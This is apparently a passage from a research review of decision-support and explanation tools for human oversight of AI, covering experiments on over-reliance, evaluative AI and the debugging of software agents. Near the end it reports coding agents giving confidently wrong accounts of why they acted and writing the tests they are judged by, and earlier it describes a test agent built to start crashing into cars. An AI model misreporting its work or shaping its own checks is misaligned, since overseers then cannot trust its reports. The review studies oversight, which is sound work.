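Option awareness has three levels. At the first, the decision maker recognises the most robust option. At the second, they understand which conditions lead to good and bad outcomes, and at the third, they use that knowledge to improve an option. Suppose three options have the same average cost, but the first has a worse worst case than the other two. A cautious dispatcher would avoid the first option, but it may become the best if the dispatcher finds that the cause of its worst case is easy to prevent.

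At these higher levels, the display becomes an exploratory tool. Drury and colleagues used a program to sort simulated fires by outcome. For small fires, sending more than three engines from Station B always worked well if they arrived in under seven minutes. The engines could arrive that quickly only in light traffic, so Station A was the better choice in heavy traffic. A dispatcher looking only at the overall spread of costs would have missed this.

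### Does option awareness improve decisions?

Pfaff, Klein, Drury and three colleagues reported four studies in 2013. Medical Xpress' *Emergency response could be faster, better, and more confident with 'option awareness'* (2013) describes one of them. Participants chose how many police or fire vehicles to send to each of 40 simulated emergencies, such as fires, riots and burglaries. One group saw only a description of the emergency. The other also saw how each possible number of vehicles would affect the likely outcomes.

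The group that saw the options sent the correct number 67 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent for the other group, which tended to send too few. The two groups were about equally fast, even though the first had more to take in. Drury and colleagues write elsewhere that such displays also make decisions faster, but this study does not support that.

A gain of 25 percentage points is large, but it partly depends on what counted as correct. If the researchers took the right answers from the same simulation that produced the display, the score measures how well people read the forecasts, which a real fire might not follow. Even with the forecasts on the screen, participants chose the wrong number a third of the time.

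The group that saw the options was also much more confident. That is reasonable for people who were right more often, but an overseer also needs to be less confident when wrong. The overall figures don't show whether these participants were less confident in their wrong answers. If the display raised confidence in bad choices as well as good ones, its users could be harder to correct.

Like the study of novice controllers, this one compared a display with a poorer one. The group with the poorer display had no forecasts, so the benefit may have come from the information rather than from seeing the options side by side. A sentence explaining that two engines would probably be too few if the fire was large might have helped just as much. A fair test against explanations would give both groups the same recommendations, some of them wrong, and base the display and the explanations on the same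 forecasts.

### Comparing options on several criteria

Combining every consideration into a single score can hide a disagreement about values. Drury and colleagues therefore built a display for a city that needs to borrow emergency vehicles from its neighbours. It shows how soon the vehicles would arrive and, separately, how much their absence would weaken the lenders. In one example, four ways to borrow 11 fire engines had the same arrival times but placed very different burdens on the lenders. Working emergency responders used the display during a week-long simulation, but the researchers reported only qualitative results, so the study can't show whether their decisions improved.

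MITRE, the American research organisation where Drury and Klein worked, has since patented a more general version. Its *Multicriteria Option Comparison Application (MOCA)* (2024) describes a chart that plots the options on each of several criteria. The criteria appear in order of importance, which determines their weight, and the user can modify the chart.

A user could probe the reward by changing the ranking of priorities in such a chart. For example, a wind-farm operator could rank technician safety above cost and see whether continuing to operate was still the best choice. If it dropped to second place, the operator would know that the advice depended on putting cost first. However, the patent only describes a design and includes no test of whether it helps people make better decisions.

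## What changes when the system offers evidence instead of a recommendation?

In the option-awareness experiment, participants saw the likely outcomes of every choice but no advice about which one to make. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI! Hypothesis-driven Decision Support*, argues that AI systems for serious decisions should generally leave out the advice too. He asks readers to imagine two friends. Bluster always announces the right decision, even when unsure, and then defends it. Prudence asks what you have in mind, gives you the evidence for and against it, and never tells you the answer. When Miller put the choice to an audience of over 100 people, only three preferred Bluster. (The names may have helped.)

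### Evidence for and against

Miller calls Prudence's approach evaluative AI. The person proposes a hypothesis, and the system gives the evidence for and against it. If the evidence looks bad, the person tries another hypothesis. The system can also narrow the options first. In Miller's example, a doctor examines a skin lesion that could have any of seven diagnoses, and the system highlights three likely ones. The doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a type of skin cancer, to see the evidence before deciding. The lesion's colour, scarring, occasional bleeding and position on the back support that diagnosis, while its asymmetry, itching and recent change of colour count against it.

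One argument for offering evidence is that a recommendation can fixate people on one answer, and that a contrastive explanation makes this worse by giving only reasons for the recommended option and against the others. Another is that evidence leaves people more in control and better fits how experts think. Miller builds on the data/frame theory, in which people start with a likely account of the situation and test it. He cites Rudolph's study of trainee anaesthetists, in which those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, but those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The best jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it.

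That finding is a good reason to show people evidence against whatever they currently believe, but it doesn't show that the first idea has to be their own. A system could recommend an answer and then set out the case against it. Evaluative AI hides the recommendation and shows the evidence for and against every option, but a designer could make either change without the other.

With an evaluative system, as with an exploratory tool, the overseer picks the question. But from an evaluative system the overseer learns how well a hypothesis fits the facts, not what would happen after an action. Such a system also doesn't help much when the goal is wrong. In Miller's own comparison of methods, evaluative AI gives no support for working out how much each outcome matters to the people it affects.

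Miller limits the proposal to infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where a person is accountable and has time to explore. For decisions made at scale, he accepts that recommendations may work better. He expects evaluative AI to take more effort and therefore to be less popular. He also admits that people who ignore explanations might ignore evidence too.

There are some signs that people do look at the evidence a system offers. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants assessed claims using an AI prediction, an explanation and evidence documents they could open. Almost all opened at least one document for each claim, and about two thirds opened every document. When people used the evidence, they relied less on the AI's advice and felt more confident. However, they chose when to open documents, so some may have opened them because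 they already doubted the advice.

### Adding up the evidence

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, turned the proposal into a working system. They used a measure called weight of evidence:

woe(h | x) = log [P(x | h) / P(x | not h)]

Here h is a hypothesis and x is one observation. The ratio compares how likely the observation is if the hypothesis is true with how likely it is if the hypothesis is false. A positive weight supports the hypothesis, a negative weight counts against it, and a weight of zero means the observation makes no difference.

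Suppose the hypothesis is that a gearbox will fail within the month, and the operator has two observations. With natural logarithms, the weights are:

| Observation | Probability if it will fail | Probability if it won't | Ratio | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grinding noise | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 | +1.79 |
| Normal oil temperature | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.69 |

The total is 1.10, which multiplies the odds of failure by 3. If one gearbox in ten fails in a normal month, the odds start at 1 to 9 and rise to 1 to 3, a probability of 0.25.

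The evidence favours failure, but the gearbox will probably survive. The operator should still repair it, because the 0.25 probability of failure is above the 0.2 threshold set by the costs of repair and failure. A display of weights alone leaves out both the starting odds and these costs. A recommendation would have taken them into account, well or badly, but an overseer who gets only the evidence has to supply them.

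Adding the weights also assumes that the observations are independent of each other, both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. If a vibration sensor picks up the same grinding and the system adds another 1.79, the probability rises from 0.25 to 0.67 even though the operator has learned nothing new.

Some evidence deserves no weight, whatever the formula gives it. Le and colleagues suggest that users multiply each weight by their own judgement of the evidence's importance, so that a dermatologist could set the weight of dense hair on a photograph to zero. This worry is realistic, as *Domain 2*, an online supplement to a study with skin-cancer images, lists "Lines (Hair)" among the seven image features used as evidence.

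Few such systems exist. *Visual Evaluative AI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) describes a web tool that takes a photograph of a skin lesion, lets the user pick one of seven diagnoses, and shows how far each feature of the image supports that diagnosis. The underlying models classified lesions about as well as ordinary neural networks, but the paper includes no test with users. *Supporting Data-Frame Dynamics in AI-assisted Decision Making* (Zheng et al., 2025) presents another skin-cancer prototype and leaves a study with dermatologists to future work. The best evidence on whether the approach helps people comes from laypeople judging house prices.

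### Guessing house prices

Le and colleagues asked 302 online participants to judge whether each of 12 houses in Ames, Iowa, had sold for a low, medium or high price. Everyone saw six facts about each house, such as its age, location and construction quality. The researchers chose the houses so that the AI system was wrong about six of them, and didn't tell participants this.

One group saw the AI system's prediction and the weight of evidence for it. A second group saw the same evidence but was not told the prediction or which price the evidence referred to. The third group, which used the evaluative design, could call up the evidence for each of the three prices but did not see the prediction.

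| | Prediction and its evidence | Evidence for a hidden prediction | Evidence for all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Over-reliance | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Under-reliance | 17.8% | 41.2% | 24.4% |
| Time (minutes) | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

The Brier score measures confidence as well as accuracy. For each house, it takes the participant's confidence in the chosen price, subtracts 1 if the choice was right or 0 if it was wrong, and squares the result. The score is the average of these squares, and lower is better. People who saw evidence for all three prices scored significantly better than either of the other groups. They were much less likely than the first group to share the AI system's mistakes, and somewhat more likely to miss its correct answers. The extra choice did not slow them down.

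Every group scored poorly. Someone who always gave their chosen price a 50 per cent chance of being right would score 0.25, better than every group's average. The reliance figures imply that participants chose the right price at most 54, 52 and 61 per cent of the time respectively, while the AI system alone would have been right 50 per cent of the time.

"Over-reliance" also means something different for the two groups that never saw a prediction. For them, it only means giving the same wrong answer as the AI system. An old house that sold for a surprisingly high price could lead the system and a participant to the same error independently. The experiment had no group without AI help, which would have shown how often this happens.

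Even when the system hides its prediction, people can often work it out by comparing the three charts. The researchers had balanced the data so that the three prices were equally common, which means the AI system's prediction is the price with the most evidence in its favour. For one house, every feature supported a medium price and there was strong evidence against a high one. All the participants who saw this chart chose medium, but the house had sold for a high price. Le and colleagues call this deceptive evidence. An overseer who follows it makes the same error as one who accepts a wrong recommendation, and may feel more responsible for it.

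The display does help when the evidence is close. In a second experiment, 95 new participants did the same task and explained each choice in writing. Those who could see all three prices often noticed when two had similar support. One wrote that "both medium or low could be viable". These participants then relied on the facts about the house or chose the slightly better option. People who saw a single prediction checked it against the facts and sometimes rejected it for good reasons, such as the age of the house. But they could not see when another price was nearly as likely.

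For 10 of the 12 houses, the group with evidence for all three prices also mentioned the evidence more often than the other groups did. People given evidence for a hidden prediction tended to ignore it, apparently because they could not tell what it supported. That may explain their high under-reliance.

Miller expected evaluative AI to give people a stronger sense of control but require more mental effort. In the first experiment, the recommendation and evaluative groups did not differ significantly in their ratings of control, mental effort, or trust. Each participant had used only one version, so they had nothing to compare it with.

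The experiment changed two things at once, because the group that saw a recommendation could not see the evidence for the other prices. The improvement may have come from the extra evidence, from the missing recommendation, or from both.

### What a recommendation does to the criterion

Benk and Miller separated the two, which let them compare people who saw recommendations with and without a tool for exploring alternatives. The flight experiments had not made this comparison. The 290 participants, recruited online in the UK, each judged 20 word puzzles. Each puzzle contained 16 words, some of them misleading, and participants had to say whether a particular theme was present. They received feedback on only the first ten puzzles.

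GPT-4 had produced the AI system's answers in advance, and 70 per cent of them were right. One group had no AI help. Of the other four, one saw only a recommendation, one saw a recommendation with an explanation and signs of uncertainty, one saw a recommendation with a tool for exploring other interpretations, and one had the exploration tool without a recommendation.

Accuracy, measured by Brier scores, did not differ significantly between the groups, and neither did sensitivity (d′), the ability to tell puzzles with the theme from those without. But the criterion (c) did. People who saw recommendations needed less evidence before they said that a theme was present:

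| Group | Shift in c compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | −0.19 |
| Recommendation and explanation | −0.34 |
| Recommendation and exploration | −0.21 |
| Exploration only | −0.09 (not significant) |

Benk and Miller call this a hidden bias because measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed it. Their example is a forensic analyst who searches digital files for a suspect. An analyst who needs less evidence to declare a match will accuse more innocent people. They conclude that designers should aim to keep people's evidence thresholds stable.

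It is much less clear whether the shift did any harm here. The baseline criterion in their statistical model is 1.16, which is very cautious. At that criterion, a person with a d′ of 1 would find only about 25 per cent of the themes present and would report a theme in about 5 per cent of the puzzles without one. Lowering the criterion by 0.34, as explanations did, would raise those figures to about 37 and 9 per cent. If half the puzzles contained the theme, accuracy would rise from about 60 to 64 per cent. So the recommendations may have moved people towards a better threshold, at least if both kinds of error are equally bad. In the forensic example one kind is worse than the other, and the analyst's caution would be worth keeping.

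A hit here means spotting a theme, not catching an AI error, so a lower criterion (c) doesn't mean that people accepted more wrong recommendations. Someone who copied every answer would take on the AI system's threshold. If GPT-4 answered yes more readily than a cautious person does, that alone would lower c, while a system that tended to answer no might raise it. To measure oversight, the researchers would have to count rejecting a wrong recommendation as a hit. With 20 puzzles and 70 per cent AI accuracy, each participant would have had about six wrong recommendations to reject, so the data for a rough analysis should exist.

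The case for exploration without a recommendation is also weaker than it looks in the table. Its shift of −0.09 has a standard error of 0.06, so the true shift could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.21 to +0.03, which includes the effect of a bare recommendation. If the groups were about the same size, the gap between exploration alone and a bare recommendation could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.1). The gap between exploration alone and a recommendation with an explanation is much harder to attribute to chance.

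The third row of the table probably has the most useful result for choosing between explanations and exploratory tools. Adding exploration to a recommendation left the criterion almost exactly where it was with the recommendation alone, and did not significantly increase sensitivity. Adding an explanation lowered the criterion further and also did not make people measurably better at the task.

Exploration may help people learn. Sensitivity rose in every group between the first ten puzzles and the last ten, most of all among those who explored without a recommendation. Benk and Miller suggest that a recommendation discourages the effort people need to improve, but they do not report how much larger the gain was. They also report that people with more knowledge of the task had higher sensitivity but were no less prone to the shift in criterion. The participants were members of the public with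 varying knowledge of word puzzles, so this result is weak evidence about radiologists or pilots.

People who explored without a recommendation spent an average of 48.5 seconds on each puzzle, compared with 28.9 seconds for those given only a recommendation. But in the house-price experiment, the evaluative design took no longer, perhaps because the recommendation group also had a chart of evidence to read.

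### What clinicians asked for

*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås et al., 2026) reports an 18-month observational study of people who, unlike laypeople solving puzzles on a website, had reason to care how an AI system reached its answer. They were a team in Norway developing a system to predict cerebral palsy, a movement disorder, from three-minute videos of babies. Specialist clinicians can usually make a confident diagnosis only when a child is one or two years old, and they rely heavily on intuition, which one described as a "gut feeling".

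The developers assumed that clinicians would want technical explanations of how the model worked, but when asked, the clinicians couldn't say what they wanted. So the team tried the system on nine babies, at first with no explanation, and waited for questions. To avoid affecting treatment, the team showed the clinicians each prediction only after they had decided what to do.

The first prediction matched the clinicians' view and drew little reaction. For the second baby, the system gave a risk of 1 per cent, but the clinicians were slightly worried. One of them asked to see what the model had detected in the video, to check whether they were "thinking alike". The developers then watched the clinicians settle a disagreement when one of them replayed a ten-second clip and pointed at the screen until the other two saw the same signs.

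The team copied this practice by adding a graph of the predicted risk for each five-second stretch of the video, so clinicians could go straight to the worrying parts. When the system gave the third baby a risk of 8 per cent, the clinicians replayed the last 30 seconds and found a clenched fist. They knew this can be a sign of cerebral palsy but is usually a coincidence when nothing else is wrong.

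The graph made checking easy for people with the right training, which is what explanations should do according to the verification account. It is not quite evaluative AI in Miller's sense, because the clinicians saw a prediction and had to supply the evidence themselves. The graph showed them where to look but gave no evidence for or against anything.

The hardest test was the eighth baby. The clinicians had judged the risk low, but the system then predicted a risk of 76 per cent. One clinician's first thought was "what did I miss?" She watched the video again and did a further assessment of the baby's movements, on which the baby did not do very well. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy, but decided to keep a closer watch.

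This looks like good oversight, since the clinicians neither ignored the system nor deferred to it. But nobody yet knew whether the system was right, and the study measured clinicians' trust in it, not whether their decisions improved. The study covered only three clinicians, and two of the paper's authors were among the people studied.

Sporsem and colleagues warn that a clinician who finds a clenched fist in a high-risk clip may conclude that the model responded to the fist, when it may have responded to something else. This illusion of understanding could lead clinicians to trust the system too much, or to assume that they have missed something when the system disagrees with them.

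### When good advice is worth withholding

Hiding a recommendation protects people from wrong advice but also deprives them of right advice, so whether it helps depends on how often the system is right. In the house-price experiment, replacing the recommendation with evidence for all three prices cut over-reliance by 20.6 percentage points and raised under-reliance by 6.6. If p is the share of cases in which the system is right, the two effects cancel when 20.6(1 − p) = 6.6p, or p ≈ 0.76. If the rates stayed the same, withholding the recommendation would make people less accurate whenever the system was right more than about three quarters of the time.

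Even that break-even point is generous, because it assumes that everyone who avoided the AI system's wrong price found the right one. If only half did, it falls to about 0.61. But the rates would probably change, since a better system would also produce better evidence.

Most systems in serious use are presumably right more often than this, so the argument for withholding recommendations has to depend on how harmful the errors are. For a system that is right 95 per cent of the time, the same figures imply that withholding is better only if following wrong advice does more than about six times as much harm as rejecting right advice. That could well be true of a dangerous drug dose but is unlikely for a routine loan, which fits Miller's restriction to higher stakes.

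The puzzle experiment doesn't settle the matter. Benk and Miller chose puzzles that were about as hard for the AI system as for people, so people lost little good advice when the recommendation was withheld. Withholding it neither helped nor hurt accuracy, but added about 20 seconds per case. For comparison, the overseers of the AI grader had 20 minutes for 82 answers, and at 48.5 seconds each they would have reached about 25.

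Some designs are meant to combine the benefits of evidence and recommendations. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that ranks hypotheses. It represents symptoms, diagnoses and treatments as a network in which each item supports or counts against others, then calculates each item's strength. In the paper's example, antivirals and antibiotics tie at 0.40, while a drug that opens the airways scores 0.31. Users can challenge the ranking by changing a weight or adding evidence.

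Yin and colleagues say that the ranking is not a final decision, but an overseer in a hurry may well treat the top item as a recommendation. The radiologists who received a ranked list of five diagnoses did this, usually choosing the first one even when it was wrong. Editable weights also have a drawback, since some of the pilots in the airport study adjusted the criteria until their favourite came first.

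Delaying the advice may be a better compromise. Miller mentions a design in which the person explores and decides first, and the system intervenes only if it disagrees strongly. The clinicians who assessed the eighth baby were in a similar position. Xu and colleagues' findings also favour waiting, because showing an AI system's diagnosis first led to worse results among both doctors and the public when the diagnosis was wrong. But people who have already decided can be slow to change their minds. Le and colleagues cite studies in which radiologists who read an X-ray before seeing the AI system's advice made less use of the advice, even though the system was more accurate than they were.

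## What have tests of interactive tools for AI models and agents found?

Hiding or delaying a recommendation changes what people see of a system's answers. Another approach is to let them question the system itself, in the hope that they learn when to believe it. Tests of such tools measure three different outcomes:

- understanding, such as knowing what the system is trying to achieve or which inputs it uses
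- prediction, or knowing what the system will do in a new situation
- decisions, or accepting its right advice and rejecting its wrong advice

An overseer needs to judge whether a recommendation is right, and knowing what the system relies on and predicting what it will advise don't guarantee that. A wind-farm operator might know that the system relies mostly on vibration, and correctly predict that it will advise keeping a turbine running, but still not know whether the gearbox will last.

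### Working out what an agent's reward favours

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) tested COViz, a tool that shows what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. The agents drive a simulated car on a busy motorway. At a chosen moment, the software makes the agent take the action it rated second best, then follow its own policy for another seven steps. The user watches a video of the original drive, in which a red rectangle marks where the car would have gone instead.

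The researchers trained three agents on rewards that gave different weights to driving fast, changing lanes and keeping to the right-hand lane. Lay participants watched four scenes of each agent, then said which behaviour in each pair the agent prioritised. In the first study, 115 people each saw one format, and in the second, 49 people each used three. The table shows the share of comparisons they got right.

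| What participants saw | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Clips of the agent only | 0.31 | not tested |
| Clips with the alternative outcome (COViz) | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Reward bars | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| COViz and reward bars together | 0.64 | 0.63 |

The combination clearly did better than either explanation alone, and the two single explanations did not differ significantly. Everyone in the second study saw the combination last, so practice may have helped there, but the first study did not have this problem. The absolute scores are harder to interpret, because the paper describes both single explanations as better than chance, yet a guess between two behaviours should be right half the time. Either the scoring was stricter than it appears from the questions, or only the combination did better than guessing.

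The combination helped most with an agent whose two best-rewarded behaviours, keeping right and changing lanes, tended to occur together. A video can't easily show which behaviour is rewarded more. The reward bars show the rewards separately, but not what either action leads to on the road.

People were poor judges of what had helped them. In the second study, 28 of the 49 participants ranked COViz alone first and 26 ranked the combination last, although they had scored best with it. In the first study, the group that saw only clips scored lowest and gave the highest average satisfaction rating, though the differences in satisfaction could be due to chance.

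COViz is a contrastive explanation, because the software chooses the alternative. Amitai and colleagues suggest letting users choose it but did not test this. They also found that changing a single action often changes very little, because the agent corrects course at the next step. When they picked scenes by how differently the agent scored its two actions, the real and alternative drives looked almost identical. The same problem would affect an exploratory tool. An operator who postponed a repair by one day to probe a maintenance system would learn little if the system ordered the repair the next day. The operator would have to keep the repair postponed for longer to see a real difference.

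### Predicting when a system will go wrong

*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) does let users choose what to look at, by querying an agent's behaviour. On the same simulated motorway, the user picks from menus where the car should start, where it should end up, and what should change or stay the same on the way, such as being behind another car. The software translates these choices into a logical formula, searches a library of recorded drives and plays up to four clips that match.

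The menus allow 30,000 queries, but every answer shows something the agent has already done, so ASQ-IT can't show how the agent would handle a situation missing from the library. Specifying the end of a clip can also mislead. A user who asks for drives that start in lane 3 and finish in lane 1 will see only the drives that reached lane 1, even if many others ended in a crash. One participant made roughly this mistake, hoping to see the agent fail at a manoeuvre that the query required it to complete.

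In a first study, 38 people with no training in logic matched queries to clips and to descriptions. On four of the six questions, about 90 per cent chose the right answer from four options. Most errors came from confusing "behind" with "in front of" or from ignoring the condition about what happened along the way. This shows that lay people can use the menus, but not that they learn anything about the agent by doing so.

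The second study tested whether people could find a fault in an agent. The researchers built an agent that drove normally until it was in lane 2 and directly above another car on the screen, then began trying to hit other cars. Thirteen graduate students who had taken at least one course in AI tried to work out what triggered the change. Eight used ASQ-IT, and the other five could page through 40 clips that an existing algorithm had selected as important and varied.

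All participants first watched two clips of the fault and proposed causes. They then used their tool to test these ideas and gave a final answer. Answers earned 3 points if exactly right and 1 if partly right. The ASQ-IT group's average rose from 1.0 to 1.88, while the other group's fell from 2.0 to 1.4. Four of the eight ASQ-IT users ended with the exact cause, compared with one of the other five, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

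The scoring partly explains the fall in the second group. Participants could earn 2 points at the start by listing the right cause among several, but had to choose one at the end, so a starting score of 2 could only rise to 3 or fall. Still, three of the five dropped the right cause for a vaguer one. They could not ask for the clips that would have shown which cause was right, such as one with the car above another in a different lane.

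Some ASQ-IT users tested hypotheses much as the abduction account says people should. One searched for drives in lane 2 above another car, then for drives above a car in any lane, then for lane 2 alone, and concluded that the fault occurred only when both conditions were met. Another began with a theory about the car falling behind in traffic that was far from correct, but reached the right answer after nine queries and 72 clips. A third participant became more confident in an incomplete answer, which the researchers attributed to confirmation bias.

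This is some of the more encouraging evidence for exploration, because someone who knows what triggers a fault can predict when it will happen again. But participants knew there was a fault, had seen it twice, and had about 45 minutes with one of the tool's designers in the room. An overseer whose system has a rare fault usually has none of these advantages.

*From Embeddings to Exploration* (Vanbrabant, Thys and colleagues, 2026) compared a static display with an interactive one for image classifiers. Sixteen researchers with a computer science background worked with one classifier for handwritten digits and another for clothing. The static display was a map that placed similar images close together. The interactive display also let users generate images for the spaces between the real ones, gradually turn one image into another with a slider, and see how the classifier labelled each step.

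Participants scored 90 per cent with the interactive version and 63 per cent with the static one when working out how an image would need to change for the system to classify it differently. The difference was statistically significant, but with 16 people the study could reliably detect only larger effects, so the true gain may well be smaller. Scores did not differ significantly on two other tasks, locating the boundary between two classes and judging which classes were most alike. The two versions also arranged their maps by different methods, so interactivity was not the only difference between them.

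In the last task, participants ranked three regions of the map by how much they would trust the system there. One region contained a single clear class, one contained real images of several overlapping classes, and one contained no real images. After using the interactive version, nine of the 16 ranked the empty region above a region they had trusted more with the static map. The tool had filled that region with generated images that the system classified confidently, and people took this as a reason for trust. A what-if tool for gearboxes could create the same misplaced trust if it returned a precise failure probability for a temperature at which no gearbox had run. Vanbrabant and colleagues recommend marking generated images clearly and showing how far each one is from real data.

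### Deciding whether to take the advice

In the largest of these experiments, reported in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025), 306 people judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. Participants first answered alone, then saw the AI system's prediction and could change their answer. The system was right 70 per cent of the time.

A control group saw only the prediction. A second group had a dashboard with five tools, including feature importance, the smallest change that would flip the prediction, and a what-if tool for editing the applicant's details. Three more groups used the same tools through a chat. One chat offered fixed options. Another, which drew on Miller's idea of evaluative AI, steered people towards the features they had named as reasons for their own first answer. The third used GPT-4 and let people type freely.

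| | Prediction only | Dashboard | Guided chat | Steered chat | GPT-4 chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| Switched from a wrong answer to right advice | 35% | 50% | 60% | 52% | 48% |
| Kept a right answer against wrong advice | 57% | 29% | 23% | 26% | 11% |
| Average time (minutes) | 22 | 34 | 52 | 45 | 62 |

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, and every group did worse than the AI system alone. But over-reliance rose sharply with every interface. People who had been right were much less likely to stand by their answer when the system was wrong, and least likely with the GPT-4 chat. They also corrected more of their own mistakes, although only the guided chat differed significantly from the control group in this. A shift in the criterion would produce this pattern, because people would follow advice more readily whether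 it was right or wrong. Each person received only three wrong predictions, so the individual figures are rough, but the drop in how often people stood by correct answers is large.

According to the paper's abstract, conversation improved people's understanding of the system, but the paper's test found no significant difference between the dashboard and the two scripted chats. The GPT-4 group did significantly worse than the other groups with tools on one measure, which compared the features people gave as reasons for their own decisions with those that mattered most to the model. Someone who understood the model but disagreed with it would therefore have scored badly.

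These results are evidence against the idea that interaction alone protects people from bad advice. Everyone with a chat had to look at two kinds of output before moving on, and the steered chat also made people revisit their own reasons, but it had no measurable benefit over the guided chat. The study did not fully test evaluative AI, though, because participants still saw the prediction.

The experiment also does not isolate the effect of exploration, because the what-if tool came with four kinds of explanation and He and colleagues did not compare people who used it with people who did not. The tool itself was limited. A loan officer who doubles an applicant's income and sees the prediction change learns something about the model's rule, but the tool had no information beyond the prediction itself about whether the applicant would repay the loan. The gearbox operator's probes were more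 useful because they showed the cost of each action if an assumption was wrong.

By contrast, an earlier study by Slack and colleagues, cited by He and colleagues, found that most participants preferred a conversational tool called TalkToModel and that it helped them perform better. The results for loans suggest that people can like a chat, and trust the system more because of it, without getting better at spotting the system's errors.

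### Tools for control rooms

Organisations that run large networks have begun to adopt some of these ideas. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025) set out a European design framework for power grids, railways and air traffic. It lists four ways in which an AI system can support an operator's thinking:

- transparency, which includes explanations
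- exploration, which lets operators investigate a problem for themselves
- animation, which prompts them to reflect or contribute, for example with a question
- mirroring, which shows them patterns and biases in their own decisions

The paper applies the framework to GridOptions, which it describes as the first AI-based decision-support tool in the control room of a company that runs a high-voltage grid. Overloaded power lines can fail and cause other failures. GridOptions searches for ways to prevent overloads over the next 24 hours and offers operators several different kinds of plans, which balance safety and simplicity differently. Operators can compare the plans' advantages and drawbacks, and they carry out any changes themselves.

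However, operators can only choose among the system's options and can't yet enter a plan of their own to compare with them. Leyli-abadi and colleagues recommend adding this feature, along with an alert whenever the system proposes an action it has never proposed before. They write that showing evidence on several options reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance, but they report no results from operators. The radiologists' trouble with ranked lists of diagnoses is a reason to test this claim before accepting it.

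### Ignoring a warning to see what happens

An operator can also explore without a simulator, by acting against the AI's advice and watching the result. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) treats such interventions as a form of exploration. In the paper's example, an AI system warns that a pump needs replacing because its pressure is fluctuating. The plant operator gets a spare pump ready but leaves the old one running to see whether the prediction comes true. She could also raise the system's warning threshold, then check whether it would still have caught past failures.

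Herrmann arranges interventions in six levels by the mental effort they require. Rejecting advice is at the first level, experimenting with a threshold is at the fourth, and making changes that affect several connected processes at once is at the sixth. He defines interventions as temporary. For example, some lorry drivers switch off their automatic brakes near motorway entrances, where cars cutting in can trigger them, and then forget to switch them on again. A button that suspended the brakes briefly would avoid this. Herrmann derived the levels from a theory of how people plan actions and did not test them.

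Ignoring a warning shows what actually happens, whereas a simulated probe relies on a model that may share the system's error. But a single trial provides little evidence. Suppose the system estimates a 0.3 probability that a gearbox will fail this month and advises repair. The operator's own estimate is 0.1, and the operator considers the two estimates equally credible. If the operator waits and the gearbox survives, the probability that the operator was right rises only from 50 to 56 per cent, because survival was likely under either estimate. If the system was right, waiting cost an average of 2 units more than the repair.

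Checking a new threshold against old cases takes less work and can draw on many failures at once. The operator would need to include both false alarms, which show the needless warnings a higher threshold would avoid, and correct warnings, which show the failures it would miss. Even then, once someone has replaced a pump because of a warning, nobody can tell whether it would have failed.

### How developers oversee software agents

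An overseer of software agents, which plan and write code with little supervision, has to judge a long run of actions instead of a single recommendation. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) report interviews from July and August 2025 with 17 developers who use such agents at work. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

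The developers did much of their oversight before an agent started. They restricted what it could do, for instance by listing commands it must never run. They also worked out a plan with it, often splitting the job into small pieces that they could test separately. They rarely watched an agent while it worked. When one went wrong, some found that correcting it midway did not work, so they stopped it, rewrote the instructions and started again.

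Most of the discussion concerned checking the finished code, which was hard because the developers had not written it and there was so much of it. Each time an agent fixed a mistake, they had to review everything again in case it had changed something else. One developer working on a large system still read and approved every line. Others took shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as a reliable record of what it had done.
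- They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the agent's reasons and summaries for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they did not know the subject, as when one developer released a feature in a programming language he had not known a month earlier.

The first and third shortcuts rely on the agent's own account of its work. One developer said that perhaps 10 per cent of the time, agents were wrong about why they had done something, but sounded just as confident as when they were right. Another developer gave the same task to two agents and took agreement as a good sign, but the agents may make the same mistakes if they learned from similar data.

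Tests are better evidence than descriptions of the code because they run it. But a test is in effect a probe chosen in advance, so it covers only the cases someone thought of, and a patch can pass every test and still not work. One developer argued that people should take full responsibility for the tests and could then ignore the code. This would shift the overseer's effort from reading explanations to choosing probes, but only if the agent did not also write the tests, and some of these developers let it write them.

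Dhanorkar and colleagues call these shortcuts necessary adaptations rather than laziness. The developers had mostly given their agents small tasks, so the approach may work less well for long ones. Because the study relied on interviews, it can't show how many errors the developers missed because of each habit.

### Changing one step and running the agent again

Some newer tools let developers change an agent's run partway through instead of starting over. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) presents AGDebugger, for teams of language-model agents that work by sending each other messages. A developer can pause the team, return to an earlier message, edit it and let the agents continue from there. *AgentStepper* (2026) adapts the conventional debugger, which runs a program one step at a time, to agents that write software. It shows a run as a conversation between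 the language model, the agent program and the tools, which developers can inspect and change. Connecting it to three existing agents required editing only about 40 lines of code for each. In a study with only 12 participants, it appeared to help people interpret what an agent had done.

Suppose an agent is trying to fix a bug. At step 30 of 40, it attributes the bug to the code that handles dates and rewrites that code, but the tests fail. The developer edits step 30 to point to the time-zone setting instead and reruns the agent from there. If the tests now pass, that suggests but does not prove that step 30 was the mistake.

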